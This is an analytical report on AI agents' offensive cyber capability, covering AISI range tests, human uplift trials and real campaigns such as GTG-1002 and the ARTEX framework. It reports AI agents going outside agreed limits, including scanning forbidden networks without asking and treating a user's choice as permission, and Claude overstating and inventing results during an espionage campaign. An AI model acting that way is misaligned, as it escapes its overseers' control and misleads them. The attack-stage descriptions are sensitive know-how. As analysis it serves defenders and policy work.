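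AISI nevertheless calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling". An agent could do better with a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person steering it. A serious attacker might well have all of these, while a typical criminal would probably not have a scaffold as good as AISI's.

Irregular reported that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This doesn't necessarily contradict the Zero Energy result, because the two organisations used different targets and "hardened" has no standard meaning. Zero Energy followed many recommended practices but had the gaps just described, so a model could plausibly defeat it and still fail against Irregular's strongest targets.

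The definition matters because OpenAI uses the same word in the top level of its risk scale, "Critical". A model reaches that level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions without human intervention. The first is that it develops working attacks against many hardened real-world critical systems, using previously unknown flaws of every severity. The second is that it devises and carries out a complete new attack strategy against hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical, and AISI considers its results to support that rating, particularly because of the second condition. The results don't show that the model meets the first condition, because Zero Energy was a single simulated network.

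### The NCSC's reading

The NCSC responded on the day AISI published the result. The title of its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) gives its overall view, but it was more cautious about real networks. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the agency warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

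It did think it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that don't meet the government's Cyber Essentials standard or its more demanding Cyber Assessment Framework. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it follows fairly naturally from the tests, since a model that can take over a network specialists designed to resist attack should have an easier time with one whose owner has neglected basic precautions.

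The NCSC also expected that defenders could detect such attacks in most cases. This helps only organisations that monitor their networks and can respond in time, and those with the weakest protection are probably the least likely to do either. The agency added that a risk assessment from 2025 or earlier is probably now out of date.

### How soon attackers could have similar models

The NCSC expects open-weight models to reach a comparable level during 2027. This would make misuse much harder to prevent, because developers can't ban people from using these models, and users can often remove the safeguards.

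The forecast is based on AISI's comparison of open and closed models. The institute tested two leading open-weight models from China, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and looked for closed models with similar results. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the ranges, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

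If the same lag applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in mid-November 2026, an open-weight model would match it between March and June 2027. But AISI warns that the past lag can't be used to predict whether open models will reproduce the unusually large jumps that began with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The figure for ranges is also based on only a few ranges. On the other hand, AISI may have slightly underestimated the open models, because it didn't try especially hard to get the best performance out of them.

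These models still struggled with long attacks. On "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had trouble sustaining a long plan. The weakness described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* may therefore have persisted in open models after the best closed models had largely overcome it.

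Open models were also cheaper to run:

| Model | Access | 100-million-token range run | Average cost per short task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | About $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | About $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open-weight | $1.19 | $0.28 |

The last column compares Opus 4.6 with GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, on tasks that both models in the pair solved every time. DeepSeek V4-Pro completed these tasks for about one forty-fifth of the cost of Opus 4.5. The figures all use the developers' advertised prices, and someone running an open model on their own hardware would have different costs.

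An attacker would have good reason to choose the cheapest model that works for easy tasks, but a low price doesn't help on a long attack if the model always gets stuck. The median successful GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy cost as much as about 140 range runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But on "The Last Ones", a much easier range than Zero Energy, DeepSeek V4-Pro made less progress than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models at hacking even when it was new.

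## How much do AI tools help people who attempt hacking tasks?

AISI's tests show what models can do to a simulated network without a person, but not how much they help someone who wants to attack one. Three studies from 2026 come closer to measuring that help. In a randomised trial by RAND, people with 2025 chatbots did little better at hacking tasks than people without AI. When RAND later ran an agent on the same tasks, it finished each of them in under an hour. In a Chinese experiment, experienced testers with a coding agent scored on average more than twice as much as testers without AI. The studies also differ in which models they used, who took part and what counted as success, so the gap between their results may not be due only to the difference between chatbots and agents.

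### RAND's trial with chatbots

AISI commissioned RAND to study how much AI helps attackers below expert level. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with 157 participants. Some were novices, and others were technical, including people with some background in cybersecurity. Half of the participants could use leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half worked without AI.

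The tasks involved network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. RAND arranged them into three attack chains, each a series of questions leading to a completed attack.

AI made no clear difference to how many people completed an attack chain. Almost everyone failed the harder chains with or without AI, so the completion counts for those chains reveal little about partial help. For example, if AI helped someone get halfway through an attack instead of a tenth of the way, the count would not change.

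On the easiest chain, which was more informative, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Aguirre and colleagues describe their estimates as generally not statistically significant, but a trial of this size could easily miss a real effect. If half of the participants were novices (about 39 in each group), and 30% of them completed the chain without AI and 48% with it, the 18-point difference would have a margin of error of about 21 points either way. The true effect could then be anything from slightly negative to almost 40 points.

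Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast, but these differences weren't significant either. The figures may understate how much time AI saves, because AI may have helped some weaker participants finish when they would otherwise have given up, and those participants probably took longer than average.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. This could increase attempted attacks without increasing successful ones by much. They advise security teams to expect more persistent attackers and to keep fixing known flaws.

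Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request at some point, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured how much help people could get from public products with safeguards. Participants could probably have done more with equally capable models that never refused.

### The same challenges with an agent

A few months later, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave the challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026). The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, and the model fees totaled less than $20. Human participants, who had eight hours and the help of chatbots, had almost never completed the harder challenges. The researchers gave the agent simple instructions that contained no meaningful security knowledge, and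 intervened only when a process got stuck.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out attacks of this kind. Unskilled attackers used to need malicious code written by better programmers, even to exploit known flaws, but an agent can now write and run such code for them. They therefore think it reasonable to assume that unskilled people can already attack many systems with unfixed flaws, or will be able to very soon.

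The follow-up did not test this on novices, however, because the researchers ran the agent themselves. They knew that the challenges had solutions, and they could tell when a process was stuck rather than slow. Without that knowledge, a novice might give up or stop the agent too early. But the researchers gave the agent no hacking advice, so many novices could probably have got the same results on these challenges.

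One model also saved time and money by using progress that a different model had made earlier on the same target, so at least one of the agent's results did not start from scratch. Sperisen and colleagues warn that real attackers' agents could likewise build on earlier progress in systems that an organisation has only partly repaired after a break-in.

The main problem with comparing the two RAND studies is that the models improved between them. The participants had chatbots based on models from August 2025 or earlier, while the agent used models available in April 2026. If R1 is what people achieve with a chat assistant and R2 what they achieve with an agent, the gap between the studies has two parts:

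R2(2026) − R1(2025) = [R2(2026) − R1(2026)] + [R1(2026) − R1(2025)]

The first bracket is the agent's contribution, and the second is that of better models. RAND measured only their sum. As an invented example, suppose nobody can complete a chain with a 2025 chatbot and everybody can with a 2026 agent. If 70% of people can complete it with a 2026 chatbot, better models account for 70 of the 100 percentage points and the agent for 30. If only 10% can, the agent accounts for 90.

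The security company Forescout's research has a similar weakness, because the models probably changed as much as the method between its two tests. Forescout first tested whether someone with limited experience could use AI chat to find and exploit software flaws. A year later, it repeated the exercise with agents that could run commands and analysis tools. According to Black Hat MEA's *Have AI agents moved from assistants to autonomous hackers?*, some public models could by then find and exploit flaws on their own, though only a few handled the harder tasks well and false alarms were common.

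The distinction between danger from better models and danger from agents matters to an AI company deciding whether to restrict agents more tightly than chat. An organisation defending its network can ignore it, since the danger is the same either way.

### Experienced testers with a coding agent

For *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people with experience of penetration testing, which means trying to break into a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. They paired people with similar experience and randomly gave one person in each pair access to Claude Code running on a DeepSeek model. The other could not use any LLM.

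Each participant had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a simulated company network. They knew only one entry address and which parts of the network they were allowed to attack. They could reach the three internal zones only through an outer zone of public-facing systems. Participants then reported the security weaknesses they found. Experts checked each finding against recordings and awarded it one to eight points based on its severity.

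| Result | With agent (20 people) | Without AI (20 people) | Agent alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13 | – |
| Highest score | 135 | 158 | – |
| Mean number of findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Reached the internal network | 13 (65%) | 3 (15%) | No |
| Total out-of-scope actions | 505 | 8 | 73 |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with the agent scored higher and had more findings. If AI had made no difference, a split at least that uneven would happen about once in 2,500 experiments. Findings that the experts rated "high" or "critical" accounted for 78% of the difference in mean scores. Model fees were roughly $7.50 per participant, about 5% of what participants were paid.

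The agent mainly helped people get inside the internal network. Those who got in found weaknesses in about eight systems each, with or without AI. The three who got in without AI were probably among the best testers in their group, while the 13 who got in with the agent must have included some less exceptional ones. If so, the agent may have brought ordinary testers up to the level of very good ones.

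The highest score nevertheless came from someone without AI. That one result doesn't show whether AI helps top experts, because the same person might have scored even higher with the agent. People without AI also made 16 findings, 11 of them serious, that nobody with the agent made, which is better evidence that the agent missed things.

The experts rejected 25.5% of AI users' candidate findings as false or duplicate, compared with about 19% for people without AI, so a company that counted raw claims would slightly overestimate the benefit of AI. A false claim of success wastes a criminal's time, but the criminal doesn't need an expert to refute it, because they can check whether they have the stolen data.

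### Did the agent need a person?

The agent working alone scored higher than the average for people using it, but it never got into the internal network. It kept working on one web application in the outer zone, where it found many weaknesses but none that got it any further. One participant's agent started on the same application, but the participant told it to switch to another when progress stalled, and it then got into the internal network. Yu and colleagues infer that people and agents can get further together than either would alone.

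That explanation is plausible, but it rests on one run, and an agent that could get inside half the time would still have a 50% chance of failing any single run. The need for a person may also depend on the model. GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardest range without human help, although it in effect started with a foothold there.

The logs record 1,131 interventions by participants, and in 48% of them the participant told the agent what to do next. Participants who intervened more often tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.70. Of two who each used around 500 million tokens, one intervened 14 times and scored 12, while the other intervened 83 times and scored 135. But intervening may not have caused the higher scores. Better testers may notice more to correct, and an attack that is going well gives them more choices to make.

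The agent also made the attacks more alike. Of the 13 people who got inside with its help, 12 did so through the same web application. This illustrates the problem with repeated attempts by one model. A defender who had fixed that application might have stopped most of them, unless the agent had then found another route.

### Actions outside the agreed limits

Testers with the agent made 505 attacks or scans on systems they weren't allowed to touch, compared with 8 by testers without AI. Four people accounted for 87% of the 505. Excluding those four and their partners, 11 of the remaining 16 people with the agent did this at least once, compared with 2 of the 16 without AI.

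Human supervision prevented some of these actions but not others. In one case, the agent found a forbidden part of the network and began testing it without asking. In another, it suggested a forbidden network among several options and took the participant's choice of it as permission. It continued even after noting that the network wasn't on the original list.

The agent working alone went out of bounds 73 times, more often than 16 of the 20 people who used it. Going out of bounds could get a legitimate tester into legal trouble or damage a client's systems. A criminal has no agreed limits to break, but an agent that enters other systems creates more activity for defenders to notice, which could expose an intruder who wants to stay hidden.

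### The missing comparison with chat assistants

Yu and colleagues measured R2 − R0, the difference between having an agent and having no AI. In their separate survey of 167 people with penetration testing experience, 159 had used LLM tools for this work in the past year. Working without AI was therefore probably unusual for many of the study's participants, and relying on it may have made some of them worse at working without it. The study also had no group with a chat assistant, so we can't tell how much of the gain required an agent.

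No published trial appears to have randomly assigned people to hack with either a chat assistant or an agent. The closest substitute is *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026), a study of a 24-hour capture-the-flag competition at an American university. Of the 95 competitors, 41 joined the study and could use a chat assistant based on three Claude models. The researchers then ran agents using the same three models on the same 17 challenges, which were new and so couldn't have been in the training data.

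The best agent scored 4,900 of the 7,700 available points, enough for second place among the human teams. It took about four hours and less than $100 in model fees. People and agents had access to the same models, so the result can't be due to a better model. But most participants were undergraduates, 17 of the 41 had never entered such a competition, and some people who competed weren't in the study. The agents also worked on their own, whereas R2 for a human attacker is what that person achieves with an agent.

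The chat logs help explain how an agent could do better than a person using the same model. Participants had said they would work through problems with the assistant, but most often they handed it the whole challenge. They tended to run the commands it suggested and paste back the output, typically within 23 seconds, and they rejected less than 1% of the suggested commands. The challenges' writer thought some participants had become little more than an interface between the AI and the computer. An agent can run commands and return the output faster, but working alone it would have to come up with the useful hypotheses and details that people with more expertise gave the assistant.

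Tang and colleagues' results also suggest why RAND's two studies are hard to interpret. Tang's best agent, which used the model Sonnet 4.5, solved 12 of the 17 challenges. With an older and weaker model, Haiku 3.5, the same agent solved 3. Sonnet 4.5 also solved 3 when it ran in the scaffold (the software around the model) with the worst results. Changing either the model or the scaffold can make a large difference, so we can't assume that one of them explains most of the gap between RAND's chatbot users and its agent.

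Human help could still improve the best agent's results. Its developers returned to the five challenges it had failed and gave it occasional hints and practical help. Together they solved two of the five, which would have put them in first place. The developers were experts who already knew where the agent had failed, so an ordinary user probably wouldn't gain as much.

An international competition in 2025 let teams choose how much to automate. Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *AI In Cybersecurity Education*, report how many of its 16 challenges the teams solved:

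| How the team worked | Teams | Mean solved | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| People directing an LLM | 17 | 2.7 | 1–8 |
| Agent alone | 2 | 5.5 | 5–6 |
| Mixture of both | 3 | 7.7 | 5–9 |

The order fits the idea that agents help and that people with agents do best. However, only five teams used agents, and teams that could build or adapt one probably knew more to begin with. The best team that directed an LLM by hand solved more challenges than either team that relied on an agent alone. The table also leaves out teams that solved nothing, so the average excludes any team whose agent failed completely.

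Other published research is hard to combine into an answer. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers and found that researchers use the word "agent" inconsistently, both for a single model with tools and for a team of models with separate planners and critics. The papers also use different baselines, tasks and measures, so their results are often not comparable. Even papers that compare an agent with a plain LLM usually measure how well the software performs, not how much it helps the people using it.

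A good trial would compare three groups: one with no AI, one with a chat assistant and one with an agent. Both AI groups would use the same model and safeguards. The trial would need about 95 people in each group, or 285 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 40% to 60%. Testing novices and technical participants separately would double the total. Yu and colleagues paid roughly $150 per person. At that rate, 285 participants would cost about $43,000, so pay alone doesn't explain why nobody has run such a trial. The tasks would also need the right range of difficulty, since the harder RAND chains were too hard for chatbot users and too easy for the agent.

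### Do novices or experts gain more?

RAND's trial hints that chatbots help novices more than technical participants, but a competition run by the training company Hack The Box suggests that agents help skilled teams more. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the company compared 120 teams using agents with 958 teams using no AI. Overall, teams with agents completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks in the same time. Elite teams completed up to 4.1 times as many, while less skilled teams did worse. The teams weren't randomly assigned, and the company sells cybersecurity training, so it has an interest in showing that skills still matter.

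The two findings may be compatible. A novice who completes one easy attack for the first time has gained a lot by RAND's measure, but would hardly affect a ranking of teams by the number of tasks they complete. An expert who already solves most of the easy tasks gains nothing on those, but can use an agent to get through many hard ones. The amount of work needed to set up and supervise an agent also matters, and it is falling. RAND's researchers got their results with simple instructions about a month after Mitchell's article appeared.

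There is little evidence on novices who use agents themselves. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) followed one computer science student with no hacking experience who used an agent framework on competition challenges. The paper concluded that the framework made getting started easier by giving the student an overview and some structure. But the student was one of the paper's two authors and had about six years of experience operating computer systems, so a typical beginner might have found it harder.

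Skill with AI may partly replace skill in hacking. In Tang and colleagues' competition, 64% of participants who knew little about security but had experience with AI achieved medium to high scores. Among those with neither kind of experience, 85% completed one challenge or none. However, the researchers measured AI experience by asking how many security challenges people had solved with AI. Solving those challenges is also hacking practice, so the two skills are hard to separate.

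### Can volunteers stand in for criminals?

Researchers often study attackers by hiring people who attack systems legally. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) HSR2* (2025), from IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, describes a study in which 20 such professionals spent two days in a simulated network so that researchers could observe how skilled attackers behave. Using these professionals in place of criminals could lead a study to overestimate or underestimate how much AI tools help attackers.

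An unskilled attacker without AI can use malicious code written by someone else, as Sperisen and colleagues note. A trial that makes the control group start from scratch therefore sets R0 too low for such a person and exaggerates the uplift. The control group may also get unintended help from AI, which would make the uplift look too small. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, points out that search engines increasingly include AI answers, so even a group limited to ordinary web search may benefit from AI.

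Motivation is another difference. According to the same standard, incentives can dramatically affect how people perform. Yu and colleagues paid the same amount to everyone who finished, however well they did, while a criminal may earn a great deal from a successful attack and nothing from a failed one. Someone hoping for a large ransom doesn't need a chatbot's encouragement to continue, so part of the "onboarding" uplift in RAND's trial may not apply to committed criminals. It may apply to curious people who would otherwise have lost interest, the group AI could add to the pool of attackers.

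Participants also had a fixed target and eight hours, whereas a criminal can spend weeks on one company or try hundreds and attack whichever has the weakest defences. For criminals who can choose among many targets, success on RAND's easiest chain may matter more than failure on the harder ones. If the gain of 18 percentage points on that chain is real, it could lead to many more break-ins at poorly protected organisations, even if AI gave no help against well-protected ones.

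The work tested in these studies also differs from what a thief does. Almost a fifth of the interventions in Yu and colleagues' study concerned organising results and writing reports, which a thief can skip. But a thief has to avoid detection, keep access for as long as necessary and turn stolen data into money, and neither RAND nor Yu and colleagues measured how much AI helps with these tasks. RAND's targets were passive, and Sperisen and colleagues say future tests need defenders who can notice an attack and respond. Against such defenders, an agent's speed and its tendency to try many things could become a disadvantage.

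Researchers may be sorting people by the wrong skill. Anthropic analysed how attackers misuse its models and concluded that orchestration, meaning how well people organise AI to do the work, now separates high-risk users from low-risk ones, and that technical ability no longer does. RAND divided its volunteers by technical skill, and Yu and colleagues matched theirs mainly on penetration testing experience. If Anthropic is right, an average for "novices" could hide a small group who know little about hacking but manage agents very well, and who gain far more than the rest.

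## What do real cyberattacks show about the use of agents?

In September 2025, Anthropic caught hackers using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into companies and government agencies. It blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. About a year later, security agencies in several countries began warning about criminals and state-backed hackers attacking organisations with agent software that anyone could download. These cases leave little doubt that agents can do most of the hands-on work in a real intrusion, but it is much harder to tell how many victims would have escaped if the attackers had worked without agents.

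### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks on roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means about five, the attackers got into about one target in six.

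The attackers built a scaffold that divided each attack into technical tasks, assigned them to several copies of Claude and stored the results. A campaign could therefore stop and resume over several days without anyone having to reconstruct its progress. People and the agent divided the work roughly as follows:

| Stage | Claude | People |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Almost nothing | Named the targets and started the attack |
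| Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets at once | Gave general directions |
| Breaking in | Found flaws, then wrote and tested code to exploit them | Approved the move from looking to attacking |
| Lateral movement | Collected login details and tried them on other systems | Reviewed the login details and approved access to especially sensitive systems |
| Stealing data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Decided what to take and keep |
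| Keeping records | Documented the whole attack | Apparently passed on access to other teams |

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort. It inferred this from the speed, volume and pattern of the requests, which peaked at several per second, faster than a person could type. Anthropic doesn't define the unit of work, but the human share is smaller when measured by time in its two timed examples. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, breaking in and looking around, while a person spent 2 to 10 minutes on review and approval. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting data, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes. The human share of the time was at most 14% in each (10 minutes out of 70, or 20 out of 140) and could have been as low as 1%.

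Performing most of the operations in an attack doesn't necessarily mean that an agent contributed most to its success, since scanners and password crackers would also perform the great majority of individual operations in an attack without AI. Claude's new role was to read these tools' results and choose the next step, which skilled operators used to do. People still made the decisions that a spy agency would care about most, such as whom to attack and what to steal.

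Claude also often overstated what it had found, and occasionally made things up. It claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work, and it presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic concludes that the attackers had to check every result carefully, and calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. This is hard to reconcile with the timed examples, in which a person spent minutes on hours of Claude's work. Perhaps software did much of the checking, since it can test whether a password works. Otherwise, the attackers must have spent more time than the examples suggest or accepted some false results.

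Outsiders have had trouble verifying this account. Critics objected that Anthropic published none of the technical traces that security firms usually provide, such as the attacking computers' addresses or samples of malicious code. Other organisations could have searched their own records for these. Anthropic also didn't name the victims or explain how it had traced the group to China. It did notify authorities and industry partners and share information with affected organisations, so some of them may have been able to check the findings privately.

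Anthropic also had something to gain from the story, because it argues in the same report that the abilities that made Claude useful to the attackers make it crucial for defence. But a company trying to advertise its product would probably have left out the fabricated results. The claim that an agent did most of the work under human supervision is believable, and the attacks of 2026 have made it more so, but the figure of 80 to 90% is still one company's estimate.

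According to Anthropic, GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on free security tools and focused its own programming on connecting them to Claude. Anthropic infers that less experienced groups could now carry out attacks on this scale. But GTG-1002 was well funded and professionally organised, so its success is weak evidence of what a beginner could do with the same tools.

### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

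Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied a much larger group of attackers in less detail. They analysed 832 of the accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing those with enough recorded detail to match the user's activity to MITRE's list of attack techniques. The sample is therefore not random, and it leaves out anyone Anthropic didn't catch.

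| What people used AI for | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Building attack tools, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguising malicious files | 65% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 56% |
| Weakening the target's defences | 55% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Only 54 people used AI for lateral movement. The rest may have moved beyond the first machine they broke into by hand or with ordinary tools, or they may never have got in. Still, few of the attackers Anthropic caught seem to have trusted Claude with this stage, even though AISI's tests soon afterwards showed that the best models could take over a small simulated network.

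Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100. Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply their parts:

risk = threat × vulnerability × impact

Guru and colleagues added up three parts to get each score: how threatening the user was, how much the model contributed to the harm the user asked for, and the actual or potential impact. They wanted a user who had built working malware to get a high score even if no victim was known. If they had multiplied the parts, a zero for any one of them would have made the whole score zero. The scores therefore measure how much an account should worry defenders and don't predict whether an attack will succeed.

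The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. If each half of the year had about the same number of accounts, the margin of error on this difference is around 7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 23-point rise. Better detection is a more plausible explanation, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. If Anthropic got better at spotting dangerous users or recorded more detail about them, the share would rise even if attackers behaved as before.

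There are also signs that attackers really did change how they use AI, moving somewhat from preparing attacks toward carrying them out. Using AI to look for accounts inside a target's network became 8.9% more common, and using it to automate the removal of data became 6.2% more common. Building attack tools with AI fell by 12%, and phishing by 8.6%. The median user had AI's help with 16 techniques in both halves of the year, so attackers didn't use it for more kinds of work. These shifts in use are small compared with the jump in risk scores, so detection probably accounts for part of the jump.

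The 54 users who used AI to help with lateral movement scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Guru and colleagues call such use the strongest marker of a high-risk user. Some of the difference probably comes from the scoring method, because someone active inside a real network has a greater potential impact than someone writing malware at home.

### Why agent users and chat users had similar scores

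About 80% of the 832 accounts involved misuse of Claude Code. However, risk scores did not differ significantly among people who used only the chat interface, only agentic coding tools or only Anthropic's interface for programmers. At first sight, this suggests that agents add little to what attackers can do with a chat assistant (R2 − R1, as defined earlier).

That conclusion would go too far, because the score does not separately measure speed, cost or the number of targets, where an agent should help most. One attacker might steal a company's customer records in a week with the help of chat, while another steals the same records in an afternoon with an agent. Their scores could be the same, although the second attacker could rob several more companies by the end of the week.

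The study also covered only people who had done something bad enough to get banned, which could hide a difference between chat and agent users. If 1% of malicious chat users and 20% of malicious agent users were banned, the banned users in the two groups could have the same average score, even though the agent users were 20 times as likely to become dangerous. To test for this, Anthropic would have to compare how often users of each product attempt serious attacks. The 80% figure isn't enough, because the study doesn't include how many of Claude's ordinary users have Claude Code. Also, at most about 166 of the accounts had never misused Claude Code, and Guru and colleagues had to divide those between the chat interface and the programmers' interface. With groups that small, they could have missed a moderate difference in scores.

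It also matters how people used the agent. Claude Code can write a program that a person then runs, much as a chat assistant would, or it can run an attack itself. Both count as misuse of an agentic tool. GTG-1002 got the maximum risk score of 100, although dozens of medium-risk users each used about as many techniques as it did (30). Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to the scaffold, which let Claude link the stages of an attack and decide what to do next. If they are right, having access to an agent adds less than knowing how to build a system around one. This fits their broader finding that technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the risk score.

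So the finding helps investigators decide which accounts to investigate, since they would miss equally worrying chat users if they looked only at Claude Code. But it is weak evidence about how much agents add to human bad actors.

### From one group's scaffold to a free download

GTG-1002 had to build its own scaffold, but by the summer of 2026 attackers no longer needed to. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) describes a free program, first released in July, that turns a goal written in ordinary language into commands and has a team of AI agents carry them out. Users connect ARTEX to a language model of their choice, since it has none of its own. Its developer said it was for authorised security testing, but attackers had begun using it by August.

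The developer took ARTEX down on 8 October and denied responsibility for crimes committed with it, as Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*. By then, other people had copied and modified it. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), summarising The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026), reports that 8,427 ARTEX control panels were visible on the internet between June and late November. About 90% of them first appeared after the takedown, so removing the original didn't stop the software from spreading. Some of the panels belonged to researchers and legitimate testers, so the total isn't a count of attackers.

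By then, criminals had handed an entire attack to AI in JadePuffer, a July ransomware operation that Happe and colleagues cite. Ransomware attackers typically lock or steal a victim's data and demand money for it. In the earlier GTG-1002 campaign, people had still approved each major step. We can't tell from a single case how often fully autonomous operations succeed or whether they are profitable.

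Several of the year's attacks were very fast. Google described a mass theft of login details that took less than six hours. According to the FBI, some attackers using ARTEX went from choosing a target to having privileged access, which gives them much the same control as a system's administrators, in under three hours. Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, attributes the same figure to Canadian officials, who were describing attacks on cloud systems. The two agencies may have been describing the same cases, so the second report may not be independent confirmation. Both were describing the fastest intrusions, and neither gives an average or a comparable time for human attackers.

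The attacks with ARTEX included thefts from South Korean financial institutions, in which the attackers took personal information on about 67,000 people. Another attack began with a supplier, the backup service ConnectWise Cloud Backup. According to the FBI's alert of 13 November, this gave the attackers access to more than 2,250 of its customers. In the version that JC Post printed six days later as *FBI warning* (2026), the attackers only attempted to sign in to that many, so they could have entered the systems of far fewer.

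On 22 October, the European Commission noticed the first signs of an attack. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attack disrupted payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation for more than ten days. The Commission took several services offline as a precaution, so the disruption doesn't show how much damage the attackers did directly. Investigators found no evidence of a broad breach of staff data, and the Commission knew of no ransom demand. It was the third cyberattack on the Commission to become public that year. Officials haven't linked the three, and attackers got in the first two times before ARTEX existed.

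Italy's national cybersecurity agency saw a campaign by six agents. One handed out tasks and reviewed the results, while the other five gathered information, mapped targets, found flaws, broke in and maintained access. In *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*, Otto (2026) describes how they worked in parallel without human help, compromised many systems within hours, and used captured machines to reach others with no direct connection to the internet. This is good evidence of lateral movement by agents, a stage that was very rare among the accounts Anthropic had studied. Lateral movement doesn't always work, though. The FBI records that security software blocked attempts to use ARTEX to reach the computers that manage a network's user accounts.

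### Old weaknesses and new victims

On 24 November, the UK's NCSC announced that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Its main judgement, in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, was that attackers were exploiting known weaknesses more quickly. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that none of the weaknesses in these attacks were new, and that the tools the agents used gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get. The agency nevertheless credited agent frameworks with "an uplift in capability".

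These statements are compatible, because the NCSC was comparing agents with human attackers who don't have them. It found that agents work faster, search more thoroughly, learn immediately from failed attempts and cost little to run at scale. None of this requires a new kind of attack. Suppose a company has 500 systems connected to the internet, and one has a forgotten password that anyone could guess. A human attacker with time to check only 25 at random has a 5% chance of finding it. An agent that checks all 500 will find it and break in.

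Cheaper attacks have a similar effect. A small business that might not have been worth an experienced hacker's time may be worth a few dollars in model fees. According to the FBI, most people who attacked with ARTEX connected it to Chinese models, especially a low-cost family from DeepSeek. Claudia Plattner, the head of Germany's information security agency, warned that bargain prices for autonomous attacks could bring "an avalanche of new cyberattacks". Her forecast was conditional, and she gave no figures.

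The agents also have a weakness for criminals, which is that their attacks are noisy, meaning they create so much unusual traffic that defenders can easily detect them. But the FBI points out that an attack may be over before anyone has organised a response. The NCSC expects that later frameworks might be quieter. Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, adds that some of the British incidents caused downtime, while others gave attackers a foothold that a person or an agent could use later.

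The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, reached nearly the same conclusion. Its *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) states that these frameworks change neither the methods attackers use nor the flaws they target, but let them attack more organisations and try more routes into each. There may be at least one exception. According to Greig, Amazon reported that Chinese hackers had apparently used an agent framework to discover a previously unknown flaw while breaking into several universities in Asia. If so, the NCSC's judgement holds for the British incidents but not for every attack. More such cases would hardly be surprising, since AISI's tests have shown models forming and testing their own hypotheses about a network.

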